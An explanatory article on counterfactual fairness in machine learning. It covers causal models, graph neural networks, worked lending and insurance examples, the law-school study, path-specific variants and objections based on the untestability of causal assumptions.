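# Counterfactual fairness in machine learning and the difficulty of applying it to networks

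## What are causal models, counterfactuals and graph neural networks?

An automated prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person's race, sex or some similar characteristic been different. Researchers first defined this criterion for data in which each person is a separate record. It is harder to apply to networks, where a prediction about one person also depends on the people connected to them.

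*Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) describes a company, Lenddo, that reportedly scored loan applicants partly on who their social network friends were and on information about those friends. The paper's model assumes that friendships form more readily between people of similar creditworthiness, and that the lender sees one noisy signal per person, such as a financial history. An applicant with no known friends gets an estimate equal to her own signal. If she has one friend, who has no other ties, and the variance of the noise is one, the estimate is two thirds of her own signal plus one third of the friend's. Two applicants with identical financial histories can therefore get different scores because of whom they know. Popular Science's *Facebook Could Check Your Loan Applications Against Your Friends’ Credit* noted that a similar Facebook technology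 bore at least a passing resemblance to redlining, the outlawed practice of restricting housing loans by neighbourhood and racial composition.

The lender might answer that its data contain no field for race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this policy "fairness through unawareness" and rejects it because other features, which it calls redundant encodings, can predict the missing one. A postcode can work this way, and so can a list of friends. Similar people tend to form ties with each other, which sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of the evidence, found race and ethnicity to be the biggest divide in American social networks. In a national survey published in 1987, only 8% of adults with two or more confidants named anyone of another race, less than one seventh of what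 random choice would have produced. Group sizes explain some of this, since members of a large majority mostly meet each other, but not all of it. Third-graders in one study had two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would predict, and middle schoolers had only 10%. A lender who knows an applicant's friends can therefore often make a good guess at her race.

This does not yet prove the score unfair. For that one needs a definition of fairness, and there are several.

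### Two definitions that compare groups

A predictor is a rule that turns data about a person into a prediction; in machine learning, an algorithm fits the rule to past cases. Y is the true outcome, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and Ŷ is the prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval. S is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which a decision should not depend. (Some papers write A and call it the "protected attribute".) In the simplest case S is either 0 or 1. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which proposed the criterion, treats the choice of S as external to the mathematics, so the formulas below do not determine which characteristics deserve protection.

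Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that both groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The vertical bar means "among people with". Equality of opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome is the good one:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

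In lending, this says that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

Equality of opportunity and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 80 of those with S = 0 and 50 of those with S = 1 would repay. A lender who approves everyone who would repay and no one else satisfies equality of opportunity, but violates demographic parity because the approval rates are 80% and 50%. If the lender instead approves 50 repayers from each group, it satisfies demographic parity but violates equality of opportunity, because it rejects 30 applicants with S = 0 who would have repaid and none with S = 1.

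Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out a perfectly accurate predictor when groups repay at different rates. They also note that a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Kusner and colleagues point out a problem with equality of opportunity: Y, the recorded outcome, may itself reflect past unfairness. For example, a borrower may default because a prejudiced employer refused to hire her, but the data contain only the default.

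For each definition, researchers usually report a predictor's gap, which is the absolute difference between the two sides of the equation. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives both gaps for predictions about the members of a network, and *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still uses them. Computing either gap requires knowing S for each person, but Zhu and colleagues point out that developers may not have this information because of privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

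Both definitions use only the joint statistics of Y, S and Ŷ. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious and prove that none of them, including their own, can distinguish between two situations with the same joint statistics. The variables in those situations may still depend on each other in different ways, so that one seems intuitively fair and the other unfair. Telling them apart requires a description of how the data were generated.

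### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that says how each variable arises from its causes. Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, define it as a triple (U, V, F). U is a set of background variables, which nobody observes and which nothing in V causes. V is the set of observable variables. F contains one function for each variable in V, and that function computes the variable from its direct causes and from background variables:

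V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i)

Here pa_i, short for "parents", stands for the direct causes of V_i within V. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows must not form a cycle. Given a probability distribution over U, the equations determine the distribution of the variables in V.

For a small example, let X be an applicant's savings in thousands of dollars, and let the equation for X be

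X = S + U

Being in the group with S = 1 adds a thousand dollars to savings, perhaps through better pay, and U covers everything else that affects them. S also has an equation, which gives it the value of its own background variable.

An intervention on a variable replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. This is different from observing that the variable has that value. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. A low reading on a working pressure gauge is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge so that it reads zero doesn't change the pressure.

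A counterfactual is about one individual and takes into account what has already happened to her. Suppose the applicant has S = 1 and X = 3, and we want to know what her savings would have been if S had been 0. Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

1. Abduction: work out the background variables from the evidence. Since 3 = 1 + U, her U is 2.
2. Action: intervene on S, so that its equation now reads S = 0.
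3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the U from the first step. X = 0 + 2 = 2.

If S had been 0, her savings would have been 2. She is the same person in the altered world because her U is still 2. If we changed S in her file but left X at 3, the file would describe someone else, with S = 0 and U = 3, whose other circumstances were better than hers.

An intervention without the abduction step gives a result for the population as a whole. If U averages 1 over all applicants, setting S to 0 for everyone gives average savings of 1. This applicant's counterfactual savings are higher because her own U, inferred from her record, is above average.

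Often the evidence leaves U uncertain. If X is recorded only as 3 or 4, then U may be 2 or 3, and the counterfactual savings may be 2 or 3, with probabilities given by the abduction step. Definitions in this field therefore usually compare distributions rather than single values. The answer also depends on the equation. If the modeller had written X = 2S + U, the record with X = 3 would have given U = 1 and counterfactual savings of 1. Kusner and colleagues call the specification of F a strong assumption, and Kaddour and colleagues warn that causal assumptions often cannot be tested with the available data. This drawback of the approach grows with the number of equations.

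### Networks and message passing

A network, or graph, consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people, and an edge may represent a friendship. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours. Each node has features, a list of numbers such as age and income. A causal graph is a different object, whose nodes are variables.

The nodes can represent things as well as people. In *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction*, Yang and Vasistha (2026) turned a lender's files into a graph with about 31 million nodes representing customers, earlier loans and single payments. On their own, the graph neural networks they trained on it did little better than a good conventional model. The best results came from adding the networks' output to the conventional model's data.

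A graph neural network computes a vector for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It works in layers. At the start, the vector h_u of node u is just the list of u's features. Each layer then computes a new vector from the old ones:

new h_u = σ(W_a h_u + W_n Σ h_v)

The sum runs over all neighbours v of u. W_a and W_n are matrices of weights adjusted during training; W_a multiplies the node's own vector and W_n multiplies the sum of its neighbours' vectors. σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) write the layer in this form in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, which introduced NIFTY, a method for training fairer graph networks. The textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* gives the same formula,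 apart from an added constant, as the basic one from which other designs start; some of them average the neighbours' vectors instead of summing them.

This procedure is called message passing because each node in effect sends its vector along its edges. A node's vector after the last layer is its embedding, and a classifier computes the prediction Ŷ from it.

After one layer, a node's vector contains information about its neighbours. After two layers it also contains information about their neighbours, and after k layers about every node up to k steps away. A node also receives its own features back. In the first layer, node u's features enter its neighbours' vectors, and in the second, u adds up those vectors, which now include u's own features. Park, Ryu and colleagues (2023) call this backtracking in *Non-backtracking Graph Neural Networks*. They regard it as redundant and propose a network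 that avoids it, but the standard formula doesn't prevent it.

A small network, which later sections use again, illustrates the effect. Ana has S = 0 and is linked to four friends, who have no other links. One friend has S = 1 and the other three have S = 0. Suppose S is the only feature, both weights are 1, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The first layer gives Ana the value 0 + (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 1. Each friend gets their own S plus Ana's 0, so the friends' values stay at 1, 0, 0 and 0. The second layer gives Ana 1 + 1 = 2.

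If we change Ana's S to 1 and repeat the sums, Ana has 1 + 1 = 2 after the first layer, and her friends have 2, 1, 1 and 1. After the second layer, she has 2 + 5 = 7. Raising her S by one unit has raised her final value by five. One of those five units stayed with Ana through both layers, and each of the other four passed to a friend in the first layer and back to her in the second.

Deleting S from the features does not help much either. Suppose all five people have U = 2 in the savings model, and the lender feeds in only their savings X. The friend with S = 1 has savings of 3 and everyone else has 2. After one layer Ana's value is 2 + 9 = 11, but it would be 10 if all four friends had S = 0. Under homophily most people's friends share their own S, so these sums tend to differ between the groups. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, give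 this as the reason graph networks can treat groups unequally even when S is not an input. Dong and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network in which the features initially have the same spread in both groups and most links run within groups. After message passing, the two groups' embeddings have moved apart.

These sums describe what the model computes. When Ana's S changed from 0 to 1, her friends and their features stayed the same, and we would need a causal model of the network to judge whether that is realistic. If Ana's S had been different from the start, she might have met other people. Her friends' savings might also have been different if one person's attribute can affect another person's features, which statisticians call interference.

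## What does counterfactual fairness require of a prediction?

In the savings example, an applicant with S = 1 had savings of 3 (in thousands of dollars) and would have had 2 if S had been 0. A lender that approves everyone with savings of at least 3 would approve her, but would have rejected her if she had belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues designed their criterion to rule out such decisions.

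### The definition

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and sensitive attribute s,

P(Ŷ_{S←s}(U) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′}(U) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every possible prediction y and every other value s′ that S could take.

The person's actual record appears to the right of the bar on both sides of the equation. The abduction step uses this record to infer her background variables U. The subscript S←s′ means that an intervention sets S to s′. On the left, the intervention sets S to its actual value, so the left side is the distribution of her actual prediction. The right side is the distribution of the prediction she would have received if S had been s′.

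Her features x appear in the formula only as evidence about U. Once S is s′, the causal model recomputes every feature that S affects and keeps everything else about her fixed, and the predictor receives the resulting values. The affected features are the descendants of S, meaning the variables one can reach from S by following arrows in the causal graph. Savings are a descendant of S in the example. If savings also determine where someone can afford to live, her neighbourhood is a descendant too and changes with them.

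An attribute flip is a simpler operation that changes the recorded value of S and leaves every other feature unchanged. The lender's rule depends only on X, so the flip doesn't affect its decision, but the rule is still counterfactually unfair.

The definition compares distributions, so it allows some randomness in the predictor. Kusner and colleagues also considered a stricter version in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one. A predictor that added fresh random noise in each world could satisfy the original definition but would fail the stricter one, because its two predictions would almost never match. The definition also doesn't require accuracy. Silva, one of the four people who proposed the criterion, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that flipping a coin would satisfy it.

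*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that meets demographic parity by admitting only the women who faced fewer barriers. Counterfactual fairness requires that each applicant have the same chance of admission that they would have had if they had been of the other sex.

The formula uses one person's record. Silva writes that the original criterion is by design not meant to guide predictions that use information from several people, such as those of a graph neural network.

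### Which variables can a fair predictor use?

Kusner and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of S.

To prove it, let W be a non-descendant of S. The model computes W from its parents and from background variables. We can substitute the parents' own equations, then those of their parents, and so on. Because the graph has no cycles, this ends with a formula W = h(U) that contains only background variables. S is not an ancestor of W, so we never use the equation for S. Replacing that equation with S = s or S = s′ therefore leaves h unchanged, and for any given U, W has the same value in both worlds. Abduction starts from the same record in both worlds, so U has the same distribution in both. W therefore does too, as does any prediction computed from W. The same argument works for several non-descendants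 at once.

Background variables are not descendants of S, so any function of U is fair. A lender can therefore base a fair prediction on U even when S affects every feature in the data, as it does when savings are the only feature. Under the model X = S + U, the lender can compute U as X − S.

The lemma also allows a predictor to use causes of S, such as the mother's race when S is a child's race. Kusner and colleagues say that anyone who finds this counterintuitive should add the mother's race to the sensitive attributes. Silva stresses that the definition doesn't require this addition, which is a value judgement for the modeller.

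### The red car

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and are more likely to prefer red cars. Members of one race are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other people. The insurer can see the color of a driver's car but not how aggressive the driver is.

Suppose U is 1 for an aggressive driver and 0 for a calm one, and S is 1 for members of the race that prefers red cars and 0 for everyone else. A driver's preference for red is X = S + U. A calm driver costs the insurer $200 a year in claims and an aggressive one costs $600, so Y = 200 + 400U. The four combinations of S and U are equally common.

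| Driver | S | X | Yearly cost | Price from X alone | Price from X − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Calm | 1 | 1 | $200 | $400 | $200 |
| Aggressive | 0 | 1 | $600 | $400 | $600 |
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | $600 | $600 | $600 |

An insurer that ignores race has to base its prices on X. Half of the drivers with X = 1 are calm and half are aggressive, so the most accurate price for them is the average, $400. The most accurate pricing formula is 200 + 200X.

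The calm driver with S = 1 pays $400. Abduction gives U = 1 − 1 = 0. If S had been 0, her X would have been 0 and her price $200. Both drivers with S = 1 pay $200 more than they would have paid as members of the other race.

An insurer that includes S in an ordinary linear regression gets the price 200 + 400X − 400S, or 200 + 400(X − S). Since X − S equals U, this price is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1. It also matches every driver's cost exactly.

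Fairness through unawareness has therefore created unfairness in this example. Costs do not depend on race, and neither do the prices of the insurer that uses race. The surcharge appears only when an insurer omits S. Kusner and colleagues note that, in this model, any non-constant price that depends on X alone is unfair, because changing S always changes X.

An attribute flip gives the wrong answer for both prices. If we change the calm driver's recorded S from 1 to 0 and leave X at 1, the unfair price stays at $400, so it passes the test. The fair price fails because it rises from $200 to $600, since someone with S = 0 and X = 1 would have to be an aggressive driver.

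Including S in a regression doesn't always make the result fair. In a second example from Kusner and colleagues, a city uses arrest records to predict crime. Segregated housing has made people's neighbourhoods depend on their race, and neighbourhoods with more police have more recorded arrests. Here the neighbourhood X affects the outcome Y directly. If Y = U + X, for instance, a regression on X and S reproduces that equation exactly, and its prediction changes with S because X does. A fair predictor would have to use U alone.

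Lemma 1 gives a sufficient but not necessary condition, and some fair predictors use descendants of S. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that combine the actual and counterfactual versions of a person symmetrically, for example by averaging. Suppose the insurer calculates 200 + 200X for both versions of each driver and charges the average. Calm drivers then pay $300 and aggressive drivers $500, whatever their race. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) found on synthetic data that this kind of averaging predicted more accurately than a model that received only variables unaffected by S. They suggest that the counterfactual records give the model extra information about how the data arose. However, averaging requires those records, which come from a causal model.

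### Why an average effect of zero is not enough

Counterfactuals for individuals require strong assumptions, so it would be convenient to define fairness without them. One could require only that the approval rate stay the same if we intervened on everyone's S:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(S = 1))

Here do(S = 0) is Pearl's notation for the intervention that sets S to 0. When this equation holds, the average causal effect of S on the prediction is zero.

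Suppose half of all applicants have U = 0 and half have U = 1, and a lender approves exactly those whose S equals their U. The lender would approve the applicants with U = 0 if everyone had S = 0, and those with U = 1 if everyone had S = 1. The approval rate is 50% either way, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their S had been different. Kusner and colleagues reject the average condition because strong discrimination against half of the population can cancel out strong discrimination in favour of the other half.

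A different average effect, calculated among people who share the same X, can be non-zero even though the predictor is fair. For example, the insurer's fair price is 200 + 400(X − S). If everyone had S = 0, the drivers with X = 1 would be the aggressive ones, who pay $600. If everyone had S = 1, the drivers with X = 1 would be the calm ones, who pay $200. The $400 difference compares two sets of people, and changing S would not change any individual driver's price.

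### The FairLearning algorithm and its assumptions

Kusner and colleagues turn Lemma 1 into a training procedure called FairLearning. Its inputs are a causal model and a dataset with S, X and Y for each person.

1. For each person, use the causal model to find the distribution of U given her x and s, and draw m random samples from it.
2. Replace her record with m copies, each containing one of the sampled values of U.
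3. Fit a predictor to the enlarged dataset by minimising its error in predicting Y. The predictor may use only U and those features in X that are not descendants of S.
4. For a new person, find the distribution of U from her x and s, and report the predictor's average output over that distribution.

The predictor in step 3 never receives S, but inferring U in steps 1 and 4 requires S, so a lender that doesn't know its applicants' race cannot run the procedure as it stands.

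Lemma 1 applies to a function of the true U, but the average reported in step 4 is only an estimate of that function. Suppose the lender's score is U itself, but it records savings only in two bands, 1 to 2 and 3 to 4. An applicant with S = 1 in the upper band has a U of 2 or 3. If both are equally likely, the lender reports 2.5. If her U is really 2, then with S = 0 she would have had savings of 2, which is in the lower band. The lender would then have inferred a U of 1 or 2 and reported 1.5 instead of 2.5. This problem disappears when the record determines U exactly.

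The causal model itself can rest on weaker or stronger assumptions, and Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded features that are not descendants of S. The modeller needs to know which features S affects, but doesn't need any equations. However, attributes such as race and sex affect so much of a person's life that few, if any, recorded features qualify. Silva objects to a later paper that equated Level 1 with unawareness. Unawareness removes only S, whereas Level 1 also removes the features that S affects.

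At Level 2, the modeller assumes there are unobserved variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features with some randomness. The modeller then uses the data to infer a probability distribution for each student's knowledge.

At Level 3, the model is fully deterministic. A common form is V_i = f_i(pa_i) + e_i, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function's value from the recorded value gives e_i exactly, and the predictor uses these error terms. The savings model is of this kind, with e = X − S. Level 3 extracts the most information from the data, but it depends on equations that nobody can fully test. Silva's example is the equation X = S + U, in which each person has the same U whatever their S. People might instead have one U if S = 0 and a different one if S = 1. No experiment could tell these two models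 apart, but X − S is guaranteed to be fair only in the first.

### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The data included each student's race, sex, score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT), grade-point average from before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year. They aimed to predict the first-year grade without bias from race or sex. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%.

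Kusner et al. judged that race and sex influence GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade, which left no features for a Level 1 predictor. At Level 2, they assumed an unobserved variable K, the student's knowledge, that is independent of race and sex. In their equations, K, race and sex determine the distributions of all three measures. They inferred K for each student and predicted the first-year grade from it, calling this predictor Fair K.

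Their Level 3 predictor, Fair Add, was simpler. They predicted GPA from race and sex alone and subtracted this prediction from each student's actual GPA. They did the same for the LSAT, then used the two differences to predict the first-year grade. A student whose GPA is 0.4 above the prediction for her race and sex gets a value of 0.4, whatever the prediction was.

They compared these with a predictor that used every feature (Full) and one that left out only race and sex (Unaware). The error below is the root mean squared error on the test set, so lower is better.

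| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | GPA and LSAT with the estimated effects of race and sex removed | 0.918 |

Fair K's error is about 6% higher than Full's, and Fair Add's is about 5% higher. Some of this extra error is intentional, because Kusner and colleagues believe that the first-year grades are biased by race and sex, and a predictor that reproduced the bias would have a lower error.

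To test fairness, they needed to know what each student's scores would have been with a different race or sex, which no dataset contains. So they assumed their Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the data, and used it to generate artificial students with both actual and altered attributes. Altering race shifted the distribution of Full's predictions and, to a lesser extent, Unaware's. Altering sex made little difference to either, because the fitted model contained only a weak link between sex and the test scores and grades.

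These results show that Full and Unaware would be unfair if the fitted model were correct. Fair K would satisfy the criterion in that case by construction. The results are not evidence that the model is correct. Kusner and colleagues defend the procedure as the usual way to assess causal methods in machine learning, and treat checking the causal model as a separate task.

Fair K discards everything in a student's record except what it implies about K. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by keeping more of the record. They prove that Level 2 fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same unobserved ability, provided that the record determines ability and that the other random influences are drawn afresh in the counterfactual world. Pearl's procedure would keep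 those influences fixed. Their method starts from an ordinary predictor and ranks each student's prediction among those of students with the same race and ability. It then assigns the student the average of the predictions at that rank across the races.

On the law-school data for Black and White students, Fair K had 8.6% more error than the ordinary predictor, and the new method had 5.4% more. Both methods removed over 99% of the measured unfairness, with Fair K removing slightly more. These results depend on an estimate of each student's ability, which nobody has observed. When Generali Lince and colleagues estimated ability with a neural network instead of the 2017 model, Fair K removed 60% of the measured unfairness and the new method 80%, so how fair these predictors appear depends on how ability is estimated.

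Robertson and colleagues tried to avoid specifying a causal model for each new dataset. They trained their model, FairPFN, on about 1.5 million artificial data-generating processes in which they knew the effect of the sensitive attribute and could remove it. On the law-school data, its predictions for the actual and counterfactual versions of a student differed by less than 0.05. But the counterfactual students in this test still came from an assumed causal graph.

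### Forbidding only some causal routes

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of S on the prediction, which is sometimes too strict. *SPARC* (2024) mentions diseases that occur mainly in one sex. If a diagnosis had to be the same for the male and female versions of a patient, it would ignore relevant medical facts.

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses a dataset of 4,526 applicants in which the university admitted 45.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women. The whole difference arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants, so sex affected admission only through the choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam consider this effect fair, and Kusner and colleagues accept it too if the choice was under the applicant's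 control.

In the path-specific version of the criterion, the modeller first decides which routes from S to the prediction are unfair. A route, or path, is a chain of arrows in the causal graph. The prediction must then be the same in a world where S had been different along the unfair routes only. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, write this condition in a form equivalent to

P(Ŷ_{s′ along π, s elsewhere} = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s} = y | X = x, S = s)

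where π is the set of unfair routes.

In a small example, an employer scores applicants by adding a rating M from their last supervisor and a score T for specialised training. S is 1 for women and 0 for men. Prejudice lowers women's ratings by 2, so M = U_M − 2S. Women choose more specialised fields, which adds 1 to their training score. Companies also give more training to people with high ratings, so T = S + 0.5M + U_T. The employer considers the effect of sex on ratings unfair, but considers its effect on training through the choice of field fair.

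One woman has a rating of M = 5 and a training score of T = 6, for a total of 11. Abduction gives U_M = 7 and U_T = 6 − 1 − 2.5 = 2.5. With S set to 0 along the unfair route only, her rating would be 7. Her training score would be 1 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 7, because she keeps the point for her choice of field and regains the point she lost through the low rating. Her corrected total is 14. With S set to 0 along every route, she would lose the point for her choice of field, and her total would be 13.

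The employer needs to know S to make this correction. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) also concludes, for linear models, that a predictor without access to S cannot in general remove the unfair influence in a variable without also removing the acceptable influence.

Chiappa and Gillam use a neural network to make similar corrections when the equations are unknown and not linear. They tested the method on data from 1,000 German loan applicants. They treated the direct effect of sex and its effects through savings, housing and checking account status as unfair, but allowed its effects through the size and length of the loan. After 4,000 training steps, the corrected predictions were right for 76.0% of the 300 test applicants and the uncorrected ones for 76.3%, a difference of one person. Accuracy fell more on census data, where the task was to predict whether someone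 earned more than $50,000 a year. Removing the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 79.4% after 15,000 steps.

Data cannot show which routes are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call this a domain-specific issue. A physical fitness test may be a reasonable requirement for a construction job but not for an accounting job, even if it has the same effect on men's and women's chances in both.

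If the modeller declares every route unfair, the path-specific criterion becomes the original 2017 criterion. At the other extreme, the modeller declares only the direct arrow from S to the prediction unfair, so all features keep their recorded values when S changes. Nabi and Shpitser find this idea in a 1996 ruling, in which an American appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". An attribute flip applies this test to a predictor. Any predictor that doesn't use S will pass, including the insurer's model that overcharges one race for liking red cars.

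## What are the main objections to the criterion?

The most basic objection to counterfactual fairness is that it depends on a causal model that nobody can fully check. Several of the other objections build on this one.

### Two models that fit the same data

In the savings example, X = S + U, where X is savings in thousands of dollars and each person has the same U whatever their S. Suppose U is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 in both groups. Call this Model A. In Model B, U has the same distribution but works in opposite directions in the two groups:

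X = U if S = 0

X = 5 − U if S = 1

Both models imply that people with S = 0 have savings of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and that people with S = 1 have savings of 2, 3 or 4. Even an experiment that assigned S at random would produce the same data under either model. But the models disagree about individuals:

| Savings of an applicant with S = 1 | Savings if S had been 0, Model A | Savings if S had been 0, Model B |
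|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

The lender's score X − S is 3 for the applicant with savings of 4. If her S had been 0, her score would have been 3 under Model A and 1 under Model B. The score is therefore counterfactually fair if Model A is true and unfair if Model B is.

Model B is far-fetched, because whatever makes people richer in one group has to make them poorer in the other. But there are many possibilities between Models A and B, which Silva describes with normal distributions. Each person has two potential values of X, one for each value of S, and ρ is the correlation between them. Data can show the average and spread of each potential value but not ρ, because nobody lives with both values of S. If someone is z standard deviations above her own group's average, her counterfactual value is on average ρz standard deviations above the other group's average,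 with a variance of 1 − ρ² times that group's variance. Model A corresponds to ρ = 1 and Model B to ρ = −1. If ρ is 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average in her own group would on average be only one above in the other. This could easily happen if part of her success was luck that would have turned out differently.

The people who proposed the criterion knew about this problem. Silva quotes a passage in which they warned that even experiments on every variable usually cannot refute a set of structural equations. They recommended treating the equations as conjectures and revising them when new data contradict them.

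*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) avoids individual counterfactuals because no one can estimate them from data. The user lists the attributes through which S may legitimately affect a decision, and the system then adds and removes rows in the training data to eliminate S's influence through the others. On census data, one version removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. However, this approach compares populations under different interventions, so an applicant can't learn from it what would have happened to her.

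### Bounds and multiple models

Even when the data don't determine a counterfactual exactly, they may limit its possible values. Suppose a lender approves 80 of every 100 applicants with S = 0 and 60 of every 100 with S = 1, and the groups do not differ in their background variables. The lender would then have approved 80 of every 100 applicants with S = 1 if their S had been 0. At most 60 of those 80 are people it actually approved, so at least 20 must come from the 40 it rejected. Between half and all of the rejected applicants with S = 1 would therefore have got a loan if they had belonged to the other group.

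This calculation doesn't require an equation for savings. *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) uses lower and upper bounds on the counterfactual effect to achieve approximate fairness when the data do not determine the effect. But the bounds can be wide. If the lender had approved 60 applicants from each group, the number of applicants rejected because of S could be anything from 0 to 40.

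Another approach is to write down several plausible causal models and train a predictor that is approximately fair under all of them. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *When Worlds Collide*, with the condition

P(|Ŷ_{S←s} − Ŷ_{S←s′}| ≤ ε | X = x, S = s) ≥ 1 − δ

The actual and counterfactual predictions may differ by up to ε, and by more than that with probability at most δ.

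Models A and B show why some tolerance is necessary. Under Model A, the applicant with S = 1 and savings of 4 must get the same prediction as someone with S = 0 and savings of 3. Under Model B, she must get the same prediction as someone with S = 0 and savings of 1. When these constraints apply to everyone, a predictor that is exactly fair under both models can only distinguish people in the middle of their group from people at either end. It is useless for lending because it has to treat the richest and the poorest alike.

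### When the causal graph is uncertain

The arrows in the causal graph may be uncertain too. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer them from data by testing which variables are independent, but several graphs can imply the same independencies. For example, if A and C are independent among people with the same B, the graph could be A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for such incomplete graphs. It finds the features that are not descendants of S in any graph that fits the data. By Lemma 1, a predictor that uses only these features is fair whichever graph is correct.

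An experiment tested this on artificial data from 100 random graphs with ten variables each. A predictor that used every feature had an average error of 0.62, and its predictions for the actual and counterfactual versions of a person differed by 0.29 on average. The fair predictor reduced this difference to zero, but its error was 1.14. Adding features that are descendants of S in only some of the possible graphs lowered the error to 1.03 and raised the difference to 0.02.

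The problem becomes easier if none of the recorded variables can cause S, which is plausible when S is sex. Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm can then classify every feature with certainty. In data on 395 mathematics students, it classified four features as affected by sex: study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. Leaving out sex and these features raised the error in predicting grades only from 3.49 to 3.51.

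This method requires only the graph, so there is no need to choose between equations such as those of Models A and B. But a lender whose only feature is savings cannot use it, because savings are a descendant of S. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones and that the data are a representative sample.

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2025), Valério, Zerva and colleagues measure how much the choice of graph affects an audit of an existing predictor. They draw many random samples from the dataset, run a causal discovery algorithm on each, and collect all the graphs that fit. For each graph, they fit linear equations, compute everyone's counterfactual features, and count the predictions that change.

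In their first test, which used artificial data with S and two features, whether a logistic regression looked unfair depended largely on the auditor's assumptions about the causal graph. With no restrictions on the graph, changing S from 0 to 1 turned 21% of the model's negative predictions positive on average, but the 95% interval was 0% to 60%. When they required that neither feature could cause S, the average rose to 58%, with an interval of 50% to 67%. When they instead ruled out an arrow from S to the first feature, the average fell to 0.4%.

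They also audited three classifiers trained without race on court records from Broward County, Florida. They assumed that race, age and sex could affect the other variables but not the reverse. Changing Black defendants' race to White, and adjusting the other variables for the estimated effects, reversed 28% to 39% of the predictions that they would reoffend, depending on the classifier. The intervals were at most about four percentage points wide, but they reflect only uncertainty about the graph, since every causal model had linear equations and no hidden variables.

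With many variables, discovery algorithms run so many statistical tests that errors accumulate. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) therefore groups the variables into clusters and estimates only the arrows between clusters. If several graphs remain possible, training penalises the predictor for the greatest unfairness that any of them implies. On artificial data with 45 variables in 15 clusters, this gave an average unfairness of 0.020, compared with 0.040 and 0.052 for two methods that estimate arrows between single variables. The results varied a lot between datasets (standard deviation 0.036). On the census data, the method cut unfairness from 0.030 to 0.014, but the probability that the predictor would rank a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 87% to 83%.

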